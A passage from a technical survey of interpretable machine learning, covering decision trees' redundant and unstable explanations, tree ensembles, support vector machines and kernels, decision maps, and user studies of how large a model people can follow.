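A linear model classifies every point correctly with two weights, 1 for y and −1 for x. The tree needs 50 leaves to reach an error of 1%, although each decision takes at most six tests, five to find the strip of x values containing the point and one to compare y with that strip's threshold. A typical rule is "if x is between 0.48 and 0.52 and y is above 0.50, answer yes". This rule is short and nearly right, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on whether y is greater than x.

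The gap widens with more features. To test whether a third feature exceeds the average of the other two, the same construction needs a 17 by 17 grid of columns for an error of 1%, which means 578 leaves, while the linear model needs one more weight.

Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, use the diagonal y = x to question decision trees' reputation for explainability. They distinguish between explaining to justify a particular decision and explaining to teach someone how a model behaves in general. They argue that a tree breaks the simple idea y = x into many rules that are no more informative to a person than a neural network's weights. They conclude that when a model cannot express the underlying pattern, any explanation is contrived, even if the model's predictions are accurate enough.

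This is a good argument about teaching, but the comparison with a neural network goes too far. Each of the 50 rules is still an exact account of what the tree does in its strip, which no single weight of a network provides. Anyone who plots the boxes for two features will also recognise the diagonal at once, though they probably won't with three features and 578 boxes. An analyst who suspects the pattern can add y − x as a feature so that a single test is enough, but this requires understanding the problem before training the tree.

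### Tests that make no difference

A path can also include features that are not needed to determine the answer. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva give the example of a tree that outputs 1 if x₁ or x₂ is 1. The tree tests x₁ first, and if x₁ is 0 it tests x₂. The path for a case with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 therefore includes both features, even though x₂ = 1 guarantees an output of 1 whatever the value of x₁.

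A set of feature values is a sufficient reason for an answer if it fixes that answer regardless of the other features. Every path is a sufficient reason, but it may be longer than necessary, as two of the four paths in the four-leaf loan tree are. The tree refuses everyone who earns up to 1,500 euros, but an applicant who earns 1,200 and pays 500 towards debts gets the reason "payments up to 1,000 and income up to 1,500", as if low debt payments had counted against them. The tree also approves everyone who earns more than 4,000, but the path for high earners with high debts also includes a condition on payments.

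A path can test every feature even when one of them is enough to explain the answer. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, consider the rule "answer 1 if any of m features is 1". Whichever feature the tree tests first, a value of 1 ends the path, and a value of 0 leaves the same problem with one feature fewer. So every tree for this rule has a path with m − 1 zeros followed by a 1, where the final 1 alone determines the answer. This follows from how trees represent the rule, so no training algorithm can avoid it.

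Paths of this kind are common in practice. In the 2020 experiments, Izza and colleagues found that on average 32.1% of the paths were longer than necessary in trees limited to six tests, and 46.9% in trees without that limit. Izza and colleagues later found at least one such path in each of two dozen example trees from textbooks and articles. Trees from algorithms that search for the smallest accurate tree did no better, with 55% to 75% of their paths affected. In a deep tree for thyroid data, one path had 40 tests, although five or six features were enough to fix its answer. (Deep trees often test the same feature more than once.)

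Removing the superfluous tests is easy. For each feature on a path in turn, an algorithm allows any value and checks whether the case could now reach a leaf with a different answer. If it could not, the algorithm drops the feature. For the applicant who earns 1,200 euros, payments drop out because both approving leaves require a higher income. Income stays because changing it could lead to approval. For the trees with at most six tests, the procedure took Izza and colleagues an average of 0.06 seconds per tree, compared with 70 seconds for training. The remaining reason contains nothing superfluous, but removing features in a different order might have led to a shorter one, and finding the shortest can take far more computation.

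Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means succinct explanations, then decision trees should not count as interpretable. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence requires, because a path is still an accurate record of the tests that the tree applied, and anyone can follow it. The results show that a path is a poor explanation of why the bank refused a loan, because it includes steps that only served to find the right part of the tree. The shortened reason is a better explanation, and it is exact, unlike the approximate explanations that Rudin objects to. But to find it, a person or an algorithm has to check the tree's other branches as well.

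### Small changes in the data

In the loan example, the two candidates for the first test were almost equally good. If one of the three low-income, low-payment borrowers who repaid had defaulted instead, the average impurity would rise to 0.330 for the payments test and fall to 0.310 for the income test, so the algorithm would start with income. The new tree would refuse anyone who earns up to 1,500, approve anyone else who pays up to 1,000, and require an income above 4,000 from the rest.

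Changing one record in a hundred replaced the first test and rearranged the others, but the new tree makes the same decision as the old one for every possible applicant. Only some of the reasons changed. The applicant who earns 1,200 is now given the reason "income up to 1,500", without the misleading remark about payments. So a path depends partly on what the tree computes and partly on the order in which training happened to arrange the tests.

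Larger differences are common, because each test determines which data reach the later tests. *Boosted decision trees* (2022), an introduction for physicists, warns that a small change in the training sample can produce a drastically different structure, which complicates any physical interpretation. With enough data the trees perform equally well, but with small samples their performance can vary a lot too. A common precaution is pruning, which removes branches that fit accidents of the training sample.

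Bertsimas and Digalakis attribute the problem to the many different trees that have similar predictive power, so that a slight change in the data can change which one is chosen. They are concerned with hospitals, where a model is often first trained on a small data set and then retrained as more patients arrive. A physician who has learned to work with one tree may then receive a notably different one. Bertsimas and Digalakis doubt that a model this unstable can provide trustworthy knowledge about the underlying medical problem, even if each version is easy to read.

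Bertsimas and Digalakis measure the change by matching the paths of one tree with those of another and comparing the bounds and answers. By this measure the two loan trees are close, since two of their four boxes are identical and only the order of the tests makes them look so different. They then use the measure to pick the most stable trees from a large collection. In six medical case studies, this improved stability by 38% on average but reduced predictive power by 4.6%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the hospital will retrain the model.

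### Searching for the best tree

The standard algorithm is greedy, meaning that it picks the best test available at each step, regardless of what later tests could do. In the two-coin example from the previous section, the label is 1 when exactly one coin shows heads. Testing either coin first leaves two groups, each split evenly between the two labels. Since neither test reduces the error on its own, a greedy algorithm may stop with a single leaf and an error rate of 50%. A tree that tests both coins has four leaves and makes no errors.

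Optimal sparse trees avoid this because the algorithm compares whole trees. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, describe the usual goal, which is the tree with the smallest value of

error rate + λ × number of leaves

This is a version of Rudin's trade-off between accuracy and readability, with a penalty for each leaf. If λ is 0.01, the error plus penalty is 0.50 + 0.01 = 0.51 for the single leaf in the coin example and 0.04 for the four-leaf tree. Nobody could check every possible tree, so for each possible first test the algorithm calculates the best and worst results that the rest of the tree could still achieve. It discards a test without further search once that test's best possible result is worse than another's worst.

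The gain over greedy trees averages one to two percentage points of accuracy, according to earlier comparisons that Babbar and colleagues cite, though it reaches ten on some data sets. The search also scales poorly to hundreds of features or deep trees. Babbar and colleagues noticed that greedy choices do most of their damage near the top of the tree and very little near the leaves, so their algorithm searches thoroughly through the first few levels and proceeds greedily below them. It is over 100 times faster than earlier optimal methods and produces trees of nearly the same quality. Slow training is a general problem with sparse models. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 data sets and found that those that explicitly optimise for sparsity took significantly longer to train.

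An optimal tree may not be the only good one. The two loan trees have the same number of leaves and make the same decisions, so they get the same score on any data set. Babbar and colleagues' method can also collect the trees whose score is within a chosen margin of the best. An analyst can then check whether a feature matters in all of them or only in some, which is more informative than reading a single tree that might have been different with another sample.

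### Tests on several features and curved tests

More complicated tests can also make a tree smaller. An oblique test compares a weighted sum of several features with a threshold, as a linear classifier does. One such test, "y − x above 0", replaces all the steps along the diagonal, and the loan classifier from the first section is an oblique tree with a single test. But the reader now has to interpret each test as a linear model, and a path with six tests on twenty features each involves 120 weights. For this reason, Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, consider oblique trees hard to interpret on most data sets. They make an exception for tests on two features, because one can draw each of these as a line in a plane.

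Upadhya and Cohen propose keeping one feature per test but replacing the threshold with a curve. The curve gives each value of the feature a score, and the sign of the score determines the branch. A single test can then send incomes from 2,000 to 4,000 and from 6,000 to 8,000 one way and all other incomes the other way, which would take an ordinary tree four thresholds. On a small artificial data set, their tree needed two tests and an ordinary tree needed six. They also proved that the saving in tests has no upper limit, using functions that alternate between two answers as one feature increases. An ordinary tree needs more tests for every additional interval, but one curve can cover them all.

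Curves on single features do not help with the diagonal boundary, which depends on two features together. For such cases, Upadhya and Cohen add tests on pairs of features, which a reader can inspect as coloured maps. All these variants move some of the complexity from the tree into its tests. Comparing readability by number of leaves is therefore fair only between trees that use the same kind of test, since two curves with ten bends each may be harder to read than six thresholds.

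### Many trees at once

The most accurate tree models combine hundreds of trees. In a random forest, each tree learns from a different random sample of the data, and the forest averages their predictions or takes a vote. Averaging also reduces instability, and Bertsimas and Digalakis say this was the main motivation for random forests. In boosting, each new tree corrects the remaining errors of the earlier ones. The statistician Leo Breiman, who helped develop both single trees and forests, gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

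Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, illustrate the trade-off by predicting household income from a survey of 4,000 Americans. A single tree with four leaves, which uses features such as the spouse's education and the respondent's self-reported social class, accounts for 28% of the variation in income in new data (an R² of 0.28). A boosted model of 500 trees of depth 6 accounts for 55%, but each of its trees has up to 64 leaves, so a full description can take 32,000 rules.

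In a single tree, the explanation for one case stays short even when the tree is large. With 500 trees, each household ends up in one leaf of every tree, so its prediction adds up the outputs of 500 rules with up to six conditions each, or as many as 3,000 conditions. Many of these will repeat or overlap, but nobody could work out their combined effect by reading them.

Most of the 32,000 rules aren't needed for prediction. Liu and colleagues treat each rule as a feature that applies to some respondents, and search for a small set of rules, with new weights, that predicts almost as well as the full set. Their method can also shorten a rule by removing its last conditions. Ten rules selected this way reach an R² of 0.50, close to the full model and well above the single tree. However, this is only one data set, and the single tree has only four rules, so the result doesn't show how well a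 tree with ten leaves would have done.

The ten rules also work differently from a tree. A tree's boxes never overlap, so exactly one rule applies to each case. Rules from different trees do overlap, and the prediction is the sum of the values of all the rules that apply. This resembles the scoring systems in the previous section, and Liu and colleagues suggest presenting their rules as a scorecard. If an organisation uses the scorecard to make its predictions, the rules are the model and explain it exactly. If it keeps the 500 trees and uses the ten rules only to explain them, the rules are a post hoc approximation and their predictions will sometimes differ from those of the trees.

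## Support vector machines and the limits of plotting a boundary

A support vector machine is a classifier whose decision boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training cases on either side. With a flat boundary, it computes a weighted sum, as logistic regression does, and people can read its weights. It can also have a curved boundary that no short list of weights describes. The obvious way to understand the whole model is then to plot the boundary. Plotting works for two or three features, and researchers have tried for decades to make it work for more.

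### The widest margin

Suppose a bank has records of only four past borrowers:

| Borrower | Income | Payments | Outcome | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 500 | Repaid | 3.0 |
| B | 3,400 | 700 | Repaid | 1.0 |
| C | 3,000 | 1,500 | Defaulted | −1.0 |
| D | 1,500 | 1,000 | Defaulted | −1.5 |

Many straight lines separate A and B from C and D. Training chooses the line in the middle of the widest empty strip between the two groups, and this strip is the margin. To find it, the algorithm gives each case a label y, which is 1 for "repaid" and −1 for "defaulted", and looks for the smallest weights that satisfy

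y × (w·x + b) ≥ 1

for every case. The edges of the strip are the lines on which the score is 1 and −1. They lie 2/‖w‖ apart, so the smallest weights give the widest margin. With amounts in thousands of euros, the result is a weight of 1 on income, a weight of −2 on payments and a constant of −1, which is the loan classifier from the first section. Its margin is 2/√5 wide, or about 890 euros.

B and C lie exactly on the edges. Such cases are the support vectors, because they hold the boundary in place. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, show that the weights are always a sum over the support vectors:

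w = α₁y₁x₁ + α₂y₂x₂ + …

Training determines the multipliers α, which are zero for all other cases. In the example both multipliers are 2.5, so the score of a new applicant x is

2.5 × (x_B · x) − 2.5 × (x_C · x) − 1

For the applicant who earns 3,000 euros and pays 1,200, the two dot products are 11.04 and 10.80, and the score is again −0.4. This longer formula is unnecessary when the boundary is flat, because the support vectors can be combined into one weight per feature.

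Deleting A or D would not move the line. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024) counts this as an advantage for interpretation, since an analyst can see which cases the model relies on. A single record can also matter a great deal. Deleting C would change where the widest margin lies and shrink the weight on payments from −2 to −0.16.

In real data the classes usually overlap, and no line separates them. Cortes and Vapnik therefore let cases violate the margin at a price. In the usual version, training minimises

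½‖w‖² + C × total shortfall

where a case's shortfall is the amount by which y × score falls below 1, and the constant C sets the price. Cases inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary then become support vectors too, so a model of overlapping classes can have a great many of them.

When the classes do separate, the expected error rate on new cases is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training cases. The number of features does not appear in this bound. A support vector machine can therefore predict well in a space with far too many dimensions to plot.

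### From weights to votes

To get a curved boundary, one can add products of features, such as income × payments, and fit a flat boundary in the larger space. The number of products soon becomes a problem, since 1,000 features give 1,000 squares and 499,500 products of two different features, or 500,500 in all.

A kernel makes it unnecessary to compute them. The prediction formula uses the support vectors only through their dot products with the new case, so one can replace the dot product with another function K that scores the similarity of two inputs:

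score = α₁y₁K(x₁, x) + α₂y₂K(x₂, x) + … + b

The quadratic kernel is the square of the dot product. With two features,

(u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)² = u₁²v₁² + 2u₁u₂v₁v₂ + u₂²v₂²

which is the dot product of (u₁², √2u₁u₂, u₂²) and (v₁², √2v₁v₂, v₂²). Squaring one number therefore has the same effect as working with all three products. With 1,000 features, it has the same effect as working with all 500,500.

The Gaussian kernel is based on the distance between the two inputs:

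K(u, v) = e^(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²)

It equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and the width σ determines how quickly. No finite list of products can reproduce it. With σ = 0.5, all four borrowers become support vectors, and the applicant with an income of 3,000 and payments of 1,200 gets this result:

| Support vector | Multiplier α | Similarity to applicant | Contribution |
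|---|---|---|---|
| A (repaid) | 0.99 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| B (repaid) | 1.25 | 0.440 | +0.55 |
| C (defaulted) | 1.25 | 0.835 | −1.04 |
| D (defaulted) | 0.99 | 0.010 | −0.01 |

The constant is almost zero, so the score is −0.50 and the bank refuses the loan. The prediction is a vote among past borrowers, weighted by their similarity to the applicant. With four voters, this explains the decision well. The applicant resembles C, who defaulted, more than B, who repaid.

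One cannot tell from the vote how income affects the decision in general. If the applicant earned 1,000 euros more, the score would rise by 0.78. A second 1,000 would add only 0.10, and a third would subtract 0.33, because raising the income to 6,000 moves the applicant further from borrower A, the nearest one who repaid. An applicant with an income of 10,000 and no debts resembles none of the four borrowers and gets a score of almost exactly zero, whereas the linear machine gives the same applicant a 9. To see how income affects the Gaussian machine's decisions, one has to plot the boundary, which is easy with two features.

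Cortes and Vapnik's own experiments involved far more features. They trained machines to recognise handwritten digits from American mail, using 7,300 images of 16 × 16 pixels, with one classifier per digit and polynomial kernels of increasing degree:

| Degree of kernel | Error rate | Support vectors per digit | Dimensions of the larger space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (flat boundary) | 12.0% | 200 | 256 |
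| 2 | 4.7% | 127 | about 33,000 |
| 3 | 4.4% | 148 | about 10⁶ |
| 7 | 4.3% | 190 | about 10¹⁶ |

Curving the boundary cut the errors by more than half, but it also increased the number of weights from 256, which can be displayed as a 16 × 16 picture, to tens of thousands at degree 2 and about 10¹⁶ at degree 7. The number of support vectors hardly grew, so their votes remain the more compact description of the boundary.

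The classifiers for a larger set of 60,000 images, with 784 pixels each, still had many support vectors, from 989 for the digit 1 to 2,765 for the digit 9. Recognising one new image takes about 18,000 comparisons across the ten digits.

The comparisons also differ from those a person would make. Cortes and Vapnik quote a benchmark report's remark that the classifier would do equally well if someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way. Scrambling leaves the dot products unchanged, so the classifier does not use information about which pixels are neighbours. A person who looks at the most influential support vectors sees loops and strokes, and may assume the classifier uses these shapes, though they play no part in its calculation.

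### Why surveys disagree

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, assess eleven kinds of model against Lipton's three kinds of transparency. They find that support vector machines, like neural networks, meet none of the three and need post hoc explanation. Khan, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI-based Intrusion Detection System for Industry 5.0*, also call support vector machines opaque, and consider them even more complex than ensembles of trees because they construct hyperplanes in high-dimensional spaces. But Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, count them as inherently transparent if the kernel is not too complex. Baker and Xiang accept them with up to three features, as the first section described.

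Most of this disagreement comes from grading support vector machines as a single class, though they have little in common. A linear support vector machine has one readable weight per feature, although its scores, unlike those of a logistic regression, are not log odds and do not translate directly into probabilities. A quadratic machine on three features has only six products, so a patient reader can go through their weights. A Gaussian kernel gives no such list, so the reader has to rely on a plot or on the votes. Khan and colleagues' objection to high-dimensional hyperplanes also applies to logistic regression, which they count as explainable.

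The claim that support vector machines lack algorithmic transparency is hard to defend for any kernel in normal use. Lipton's test was whether training provably converges to a single solution. Cortes and Vapnik's training problem has one optimal decision function, which standard methods find, so support vector machines pass this test more clearly than linear regression with duplicate features.

Cortes and Vapnik point out in a note that the decision function is unique but can be written in terms of different support vectors. Suppose two borrowers who repaid form the left corners of a rectangle and two who defaulted form the right corners, with the boundary running down the middle. Either the upper pair or the lower pair alone is enough to produce this boundary. A lender using one version of the model would explain a refusal by the applicant's resemblance to the upper defaulter, and a lender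 using the other would cite resemblance to the lower one, although both versions make identical decisions.

### Attempts to restore the picture

The simplest way to get a plot is to train on fewer features. If an analyst finds three features that predict well, a plot shows the resulting machine completely, whatever its kernel. But there are about 166 million ways to choose three features out of 1,000, and the search has the same trouble as the lasso with near-duplicate features and with signals spread across many features.

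Compressing all the features into three new ones keeps more of the information. The plot is again complete, because the machine receives only the three new values. Its axes are usually mixtures of the original features. If the compression and the boundary are both linear, an analyst can multiply the three weights by the proportions in each mixture and add up the results to get one weight per original feature. The machine is then a linear classifier with 1,000 weights. A curved boundary can't be converted this way, so the plot is still exact, but its axes don't correspond to named features.

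A nomogram shows how a model calculates its output instead of plotting the decision boundary. The user looks up the points for each feature's value on that feature's scale and finds the total on a final scale. According to *Support vector machines/relevance vector machine for remote sensing classification* (2011), Jakulin and colleagues applied nomograms to support vector machines in 2005. The whole model fits on one page, and *On Integrating Information Visualization Techniques into Data Mining* (2015) explains that the dimension of the drawing depends on the kernel, not the number of features.

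This works if the kernel is a sum of separate kernels, one for each feature. The contribution of feature j to the score is then

f_j(x_j) = α₁y₁K_j(x₁_j, x_j) + α₂y₂K_j(x₂_j, x_j) + …

which depends on that feature alone, so one can draw it as a curve or a scale. The support vectors disappear from view, and the machine becomes a generalised additive model. The ordinary Gaussian kernel does not qualify. Since e^(−(a + b)) = e^(−a) × e^(−b), it is a product over the features, and the effect of one feature depends on all the others. An analyst can use a sum of one-feature Gaussian kernels instead and still get curved effects, but the machine then cannot represent interactions. So the nomogram is exact only for machines that are simple in this respect.

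Soto-Larrosa, Torrado and Huertas (2026), in *Structural interpretability in SVMs with truncated orthogonal polynomial kernels*, measure how far a machine is from being that simple. They use a kernel for which the trained decision function, apart from its constant, is exactly a finite sum of polynomials. This lets them compute what share of the function's squared size, in the norm that training penalises, comes from single features, from pairs and from larger groups. Two machines with similar accuracy can have quite different shares. If nearly all of the squared size comes from single features, a set of curves will describe most of the function. But the shares do not describe the function itself, and the full sum quickly becomes too long to read. With polynomials up to degree 2 in each feature, it has 27 terms for three features and 59,049 for ten.

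Other methods explain a trained support vector machine without changing it. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe one that reports the most influential support vectors for a given case, and another that converts a flat boundary into a set of non-overlapping rules. If each rule only sets bounds on single features, the resulting boundary is a staircase like the one in the section on trees.

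### Slices

One can plot a two-dimensional slice of any classifier with numerical inputs by varying two features, keeping the others fixed and colouring each point of the resulting plane by the model's output. An image with 784 pixels has 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 such slices, which would take about 85 hours to view at one per second. In another image the remaining 782 pixels have different values, so there are another 306,936 slices to view.

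For a linear model, the choice of fixed values hardly matters. Changing them shifts the line in the slice without rotating it, so one slice per pair of features gives all the slopes. When features interact, slices can contradict each other. In a three-coin version of the two-coin example, the label is 1 when the number of heads is odd. If the third coin shows tails, the slice for the other two has label 1 when exactly one of them is heads. Changing the third coin to heads reverses every label in the slice. Both slices are correct, but anyone who saw only one of them would learn the wrong rule.

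Many slices of an image classifier are also blank. Suppose a linear classifier gives an image a score of 3, and changing any one pixel between black and white moves the score by at most 0.1. Changing two pixels then moves it by at most 0.2, so all 306,936 two-pixel slices through the image have a single colour. Changing only 30 pixels may still be enough to reach the boundary.

### Decision maps

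A decision map is meant to show the whole input space in one picture. First, a projection method such as t-SNE or UMAP places the known cases on a plane so that similar cases lie close together. An inverse projection then learns to turn any point on the plane back into a full set of feature values. It produces an artificial input for each pixel of the map, and the classifier labels that input. Each pixel is coloured by its label, so each class appears as a region of one colour.

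In *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, Wang and Telea (2024) asked which part of the input space decision maps show. They started with three measurements of iris flowers, so that they could draw the true boundary in full, and compared three mapping methods on six classifiers, including a support vector machine. Each map was a curved sheet inside the three-dimensional space. The sheet crossed the true boundary at roughly a right angle, and the lines on the map marked where they met. For the decision tree, the true region of one class had two separate pieces, but only one of the three maps showed both.

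Wang and Telea then measured the sheet's dimension in data with 10 to 784 features, where nobody can draw it. For a small neighbourhood of points, they counted how many directions it takes to account for 95% of the variation. The digit images needed about 53. Two of the three mapping methods gave exactly 2 almost everywhere, and the third averaged 2.2. Some patches of the third method's maps seemed to have up to nine dimensions because the sheet was more crumpled there, but such patches also came out close to 2 when they sampled them more finely.

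Wang and Telea checked that a flat picture corresponds to a surface because mathematicians know of curves and surfaces so convoluted that they fill a space of higher dimension. Maps limited to a surface can still be useful. In the iris data, they correctly showed that some classifiers have smooth boundaries and others have ragged ones. But a 500 × 500 map shows a classifier's outputs for only 250,000 artificial inputs, while there are about 10²³⁶ possible images of 784 pixels even if each pixel is only black or white. None of the three methods tries to sample the space near the true boundary, which is the part a reader most wants to see.

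Telea and different co-authors have since published two replies. In *LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026), the user can move the sheet. For each case, a neural network records in 16 numbers the information that the projection loses. When the user picks a target case and moves a slider, part of the sheet bends towards the target and the map changes to match. The sheets from 50 slider positions together covered a region of about three dimensions instead of two, and Wang and colleagues expect more targets to add more dimensions. But a viewer still sees only one sheet at a time, and ten independent directions with 50 positions each would give about 10¹⁷ maps. The method is therefore more useful for exploring around a particular case than for surveying a whole classifier.

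Watkin, Archambault and Telea (2026), in *ShapDBM*, address a different fault, which is that maps of complicated data break up into tiny islands. They arrange the cases by Shapley values instead of raw pixels. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output across all combinations of the other features, so two images end up close together if the classifier treats them alike for similar reasons. They then check how many images land in a territory of the class that the classifier actually assigns to them:

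| Images | Accuracy of the classifier | Map based on pixels | Map based on Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| House numbers | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| Planes, cats, deer and ships | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

For the house numbers, the older map misplaces three in four images, and its fragments wrongly make the classifier look poor. The new map is far better on this set but slightly worse on the other two. On the last set, both maps misplace more than half of the images, and the artificial images used to make them no longer resemble the originals. Watkin and colleagues don't consider this a problem, because the map is meant to show the classifier's behaviour and not the data. However, users can learn little about how the classifier will treat real photographs from how it classifies these blurred images.

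The house-number map showed that the digits 3 and 7 each had several separate regions, for bright digits on a dark background and for dark digits on a bright one. Watkin and colleagues removed the brightness from the images of these two digits, retrained the network and gained 1.3 percentage points of accuracy. The gain warrants some caution, because nobody can filter only the 3s and 7s among new images without already knowing which ones they are.

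Another approach is to choose a projection that separates the classes well. *Interpretable Visualizations of Data Spaces for Classification Problems* (Jorgensen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this for problems in chemistry by combining supervised and unsupervised methods. Any projection that uses the labels needs to be checked on fresh data. If there are more features than cases, some flat boundary will almost always separate the classes perfectly, even if the labels are random, so a clean border on the map is then no evidence of a real pattern.

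### Distances become nearly equal

Plots also mislead because distances behave differently in high dimensions. Take two random points whose features are independent and equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. The squared difference in one feature averages 1/6, so with d features the distance is about √(d/6). Its standard deviation stays near 0.24 however many features there are:

| Features | Average distance | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
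|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 48% |
| 10 | 1.27 | 0.24 | 19% |
| 100 | 4.1 | 0.24 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 40.8 | 0.24 | 0.6% |

When data has two features, some points are close together and others are far apart, but with 10,000 features every point is almost equally far from every other. A flat plot can't reproduce this, because at most three points on a plane can all be the same distance from each other. Projecting the data onto a plane therefore makes some points look like close neighbours when they aren't.

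The Gaussian kernel has the same problem. Suppose σ is half the average distance, so that a support vector at the average distance has a similarity of 0.135. With two features, a support vector one standard deviation closer has a similarity of 0.58, and its vote counts about four times as much. With 10,000 features, its similarity is only 0.139. All votes then count almost equally, and "this applicant resembles borrower C" no longer explains the decision, because the applicant resembles everyone almost equally.

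The effect is weaker in real data because features are not independent. Neighbouring pixels, for example, tend to have similar values. Wang and Telea cite published estimates that the handwritten digits have an effective dimension of 13 to 33, rather than 784. If the digits behaved like random points in that many dimensions, the standard deviation of the distances between them would be 10% to 16% of the average distance, rather than 2%. This helps explain why similarity-based methods work on digits at all.

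### Small changes add up

The other effect is on the distance to the boundary. If every weight in a linear score is 1 or −1, shifting each feature by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score adds 0.01 per feature. The score therefore rises by 0.1 with 10 features and by 100 with 10,000.

Scores also tend to be larger when there are more features, so the comparison needs a scale. If the features are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the constant is zero, the typical score is √d. By the distance formula from the section on linear models, a case with that score lies √d/‖w‖ = 1 from the boundary, whatever the number of features:

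| Features | Rise in score from shifts of 0.01 | Typical score | Distance to boundary | Typical distance between two cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 32 | 1 | 45 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 141 |

With 10 features, changing each one by a hundredth of its standard deviation shifts the score by 3% of its typical size, which rarely changes the answer. With 10,000 features, the same change shifts the score by its full typical size, which is enough to move a typical case to the boundary. A wide margin offers little protection because it is a straight-line distance, and 10,000 shifts of 0.01 add up to a straight-line distance of 1.

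The shifts have this effect only if they all push the score the same way. With random signs they mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by about 1 instead of 100. For the same reason, a plot along directions unrelated to the weights can miss a nearby boundary. With 10,000 features, a typical case lies 1 from the boundary along the shortest route but about 100 from it in a random direction, so the plot would show the case far from the boundary. For a linear machine, the smallest change per feature that reaches the boundary can be calculated without a plot, by dividing the score by the sum of the absolute weights.

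## How large a model people can follow

Lipton argued that people can simulate only small models, but he left the limit vague. Since 2018, researchers have tested this limit by showing people models and measuring what they can work out from them. Most participants were laypeople recruited online, and most of the models had fewer than ten features.

### Calculating the answer by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, gave 1,000 people a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. Each model had two, three or five features with no real-world meaning. Participants first worked out the model's yes-or-no answer for one case. They then had to say what the answer would be if one feature changed slightly. For this "what if" question they could see their earlier calculations but had no space to redo them.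 Guessing would give 50% on either task and 25% on both together. The results cover the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried to answer correctly:

| Model | Simulation correct | "What if" correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People did best with trees on both tasks. With the network, they did no better than guessing on the "what if" task, and the four-point gap between the network and logistic regression in simulation could be due to chance. Slack and colleagues describe the network as having one hidden layer of three units, but the worksheet they reproduce has two such layers, which makes 25 parameters with two features. Some people needed more than half an hour to work through it.

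Only 72% of the people who had simulated the logistic regression correctly also got the "what if" question right, even though updating the total takes just one multiplication and one addition. Among those who had simulated it wrongly, 46% got the question right, about what guessing would give.

Part of the gap between trees and logistic regression may come from the presentation. Participants followed the tree on a diagram by making comparisons only, whereas the logistic regression worksheet had them multiply, add and then convert the total into a probability. That conversion was unnecessary, since the sign of the total already determines the answer. A better worksheet might have raised the 64%.

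### Counting operations

To compare models of different kinds, Slack and colleagues counted the operations a computer performs to classify one case. In their trees, each test takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the path has ended, and comparing the value with the threshold. The leaf takes two more, so a path of five tests takes 17 operations and a path of ten takes 32.

Participants took longer as the number of operations rose. Their accuracy clearly fell only for trees, perhaps because the other two kinds of model covered a narrower range of sizes. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations. Slack and colleagues suggest that this may be near the limit of what people can follow, but they tested no tree or logistic regression of that size, so the cause could be the kind of model instead. They also dropped a planned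 data set with ten features because people in the pilot studies took too long.

By this count, the spam filter from the section on linear models is far beyond what participants could manage, because it needs 400 additions for an e-mail containing 400 of its words. But the count gives every operation the same weight, however hard it is, so checking whether 13 is more than 11 counts as much as multiplying −85 by −2.42.

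### Longer rule lists

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied which kinds of complexity slow people down. They used decision sets, which are lists of rules such as "if it is rainy and the alien is grumpy, recommend dairy or vegetables". The rules were about meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Lage and colleagues varied the rules and measured how long correct answers took:

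| Addition to the rules | Extra time, meals | Extra time, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each recommendation | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from zero. A new concept is a combination of conditions that the rules use repeatedly, such as "windy or raining". Naming the combination and referring back to it made people 8 to 13 seconds slower than spelling it out within the line. Lage and colleagues had expected naming to make people faster.

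An extra line adds little difficulty, probably because readers can skip lines that don't apply, just as they can ignore most branches of a tree. They can't skip a concept that the answer depends on. Slack and colleagues found that accuracy fell on longer tree paths, which fits this explanation because readers have to follow every test on a path.

None of these additions had a clear effect on accuracy. However, Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and in pilot studies time pressure made people much less accurate. The researchers also excluded most of the 900 people they recruited, mainly for failing practice questions, so the remaining 367 had already shown that they could do the task.

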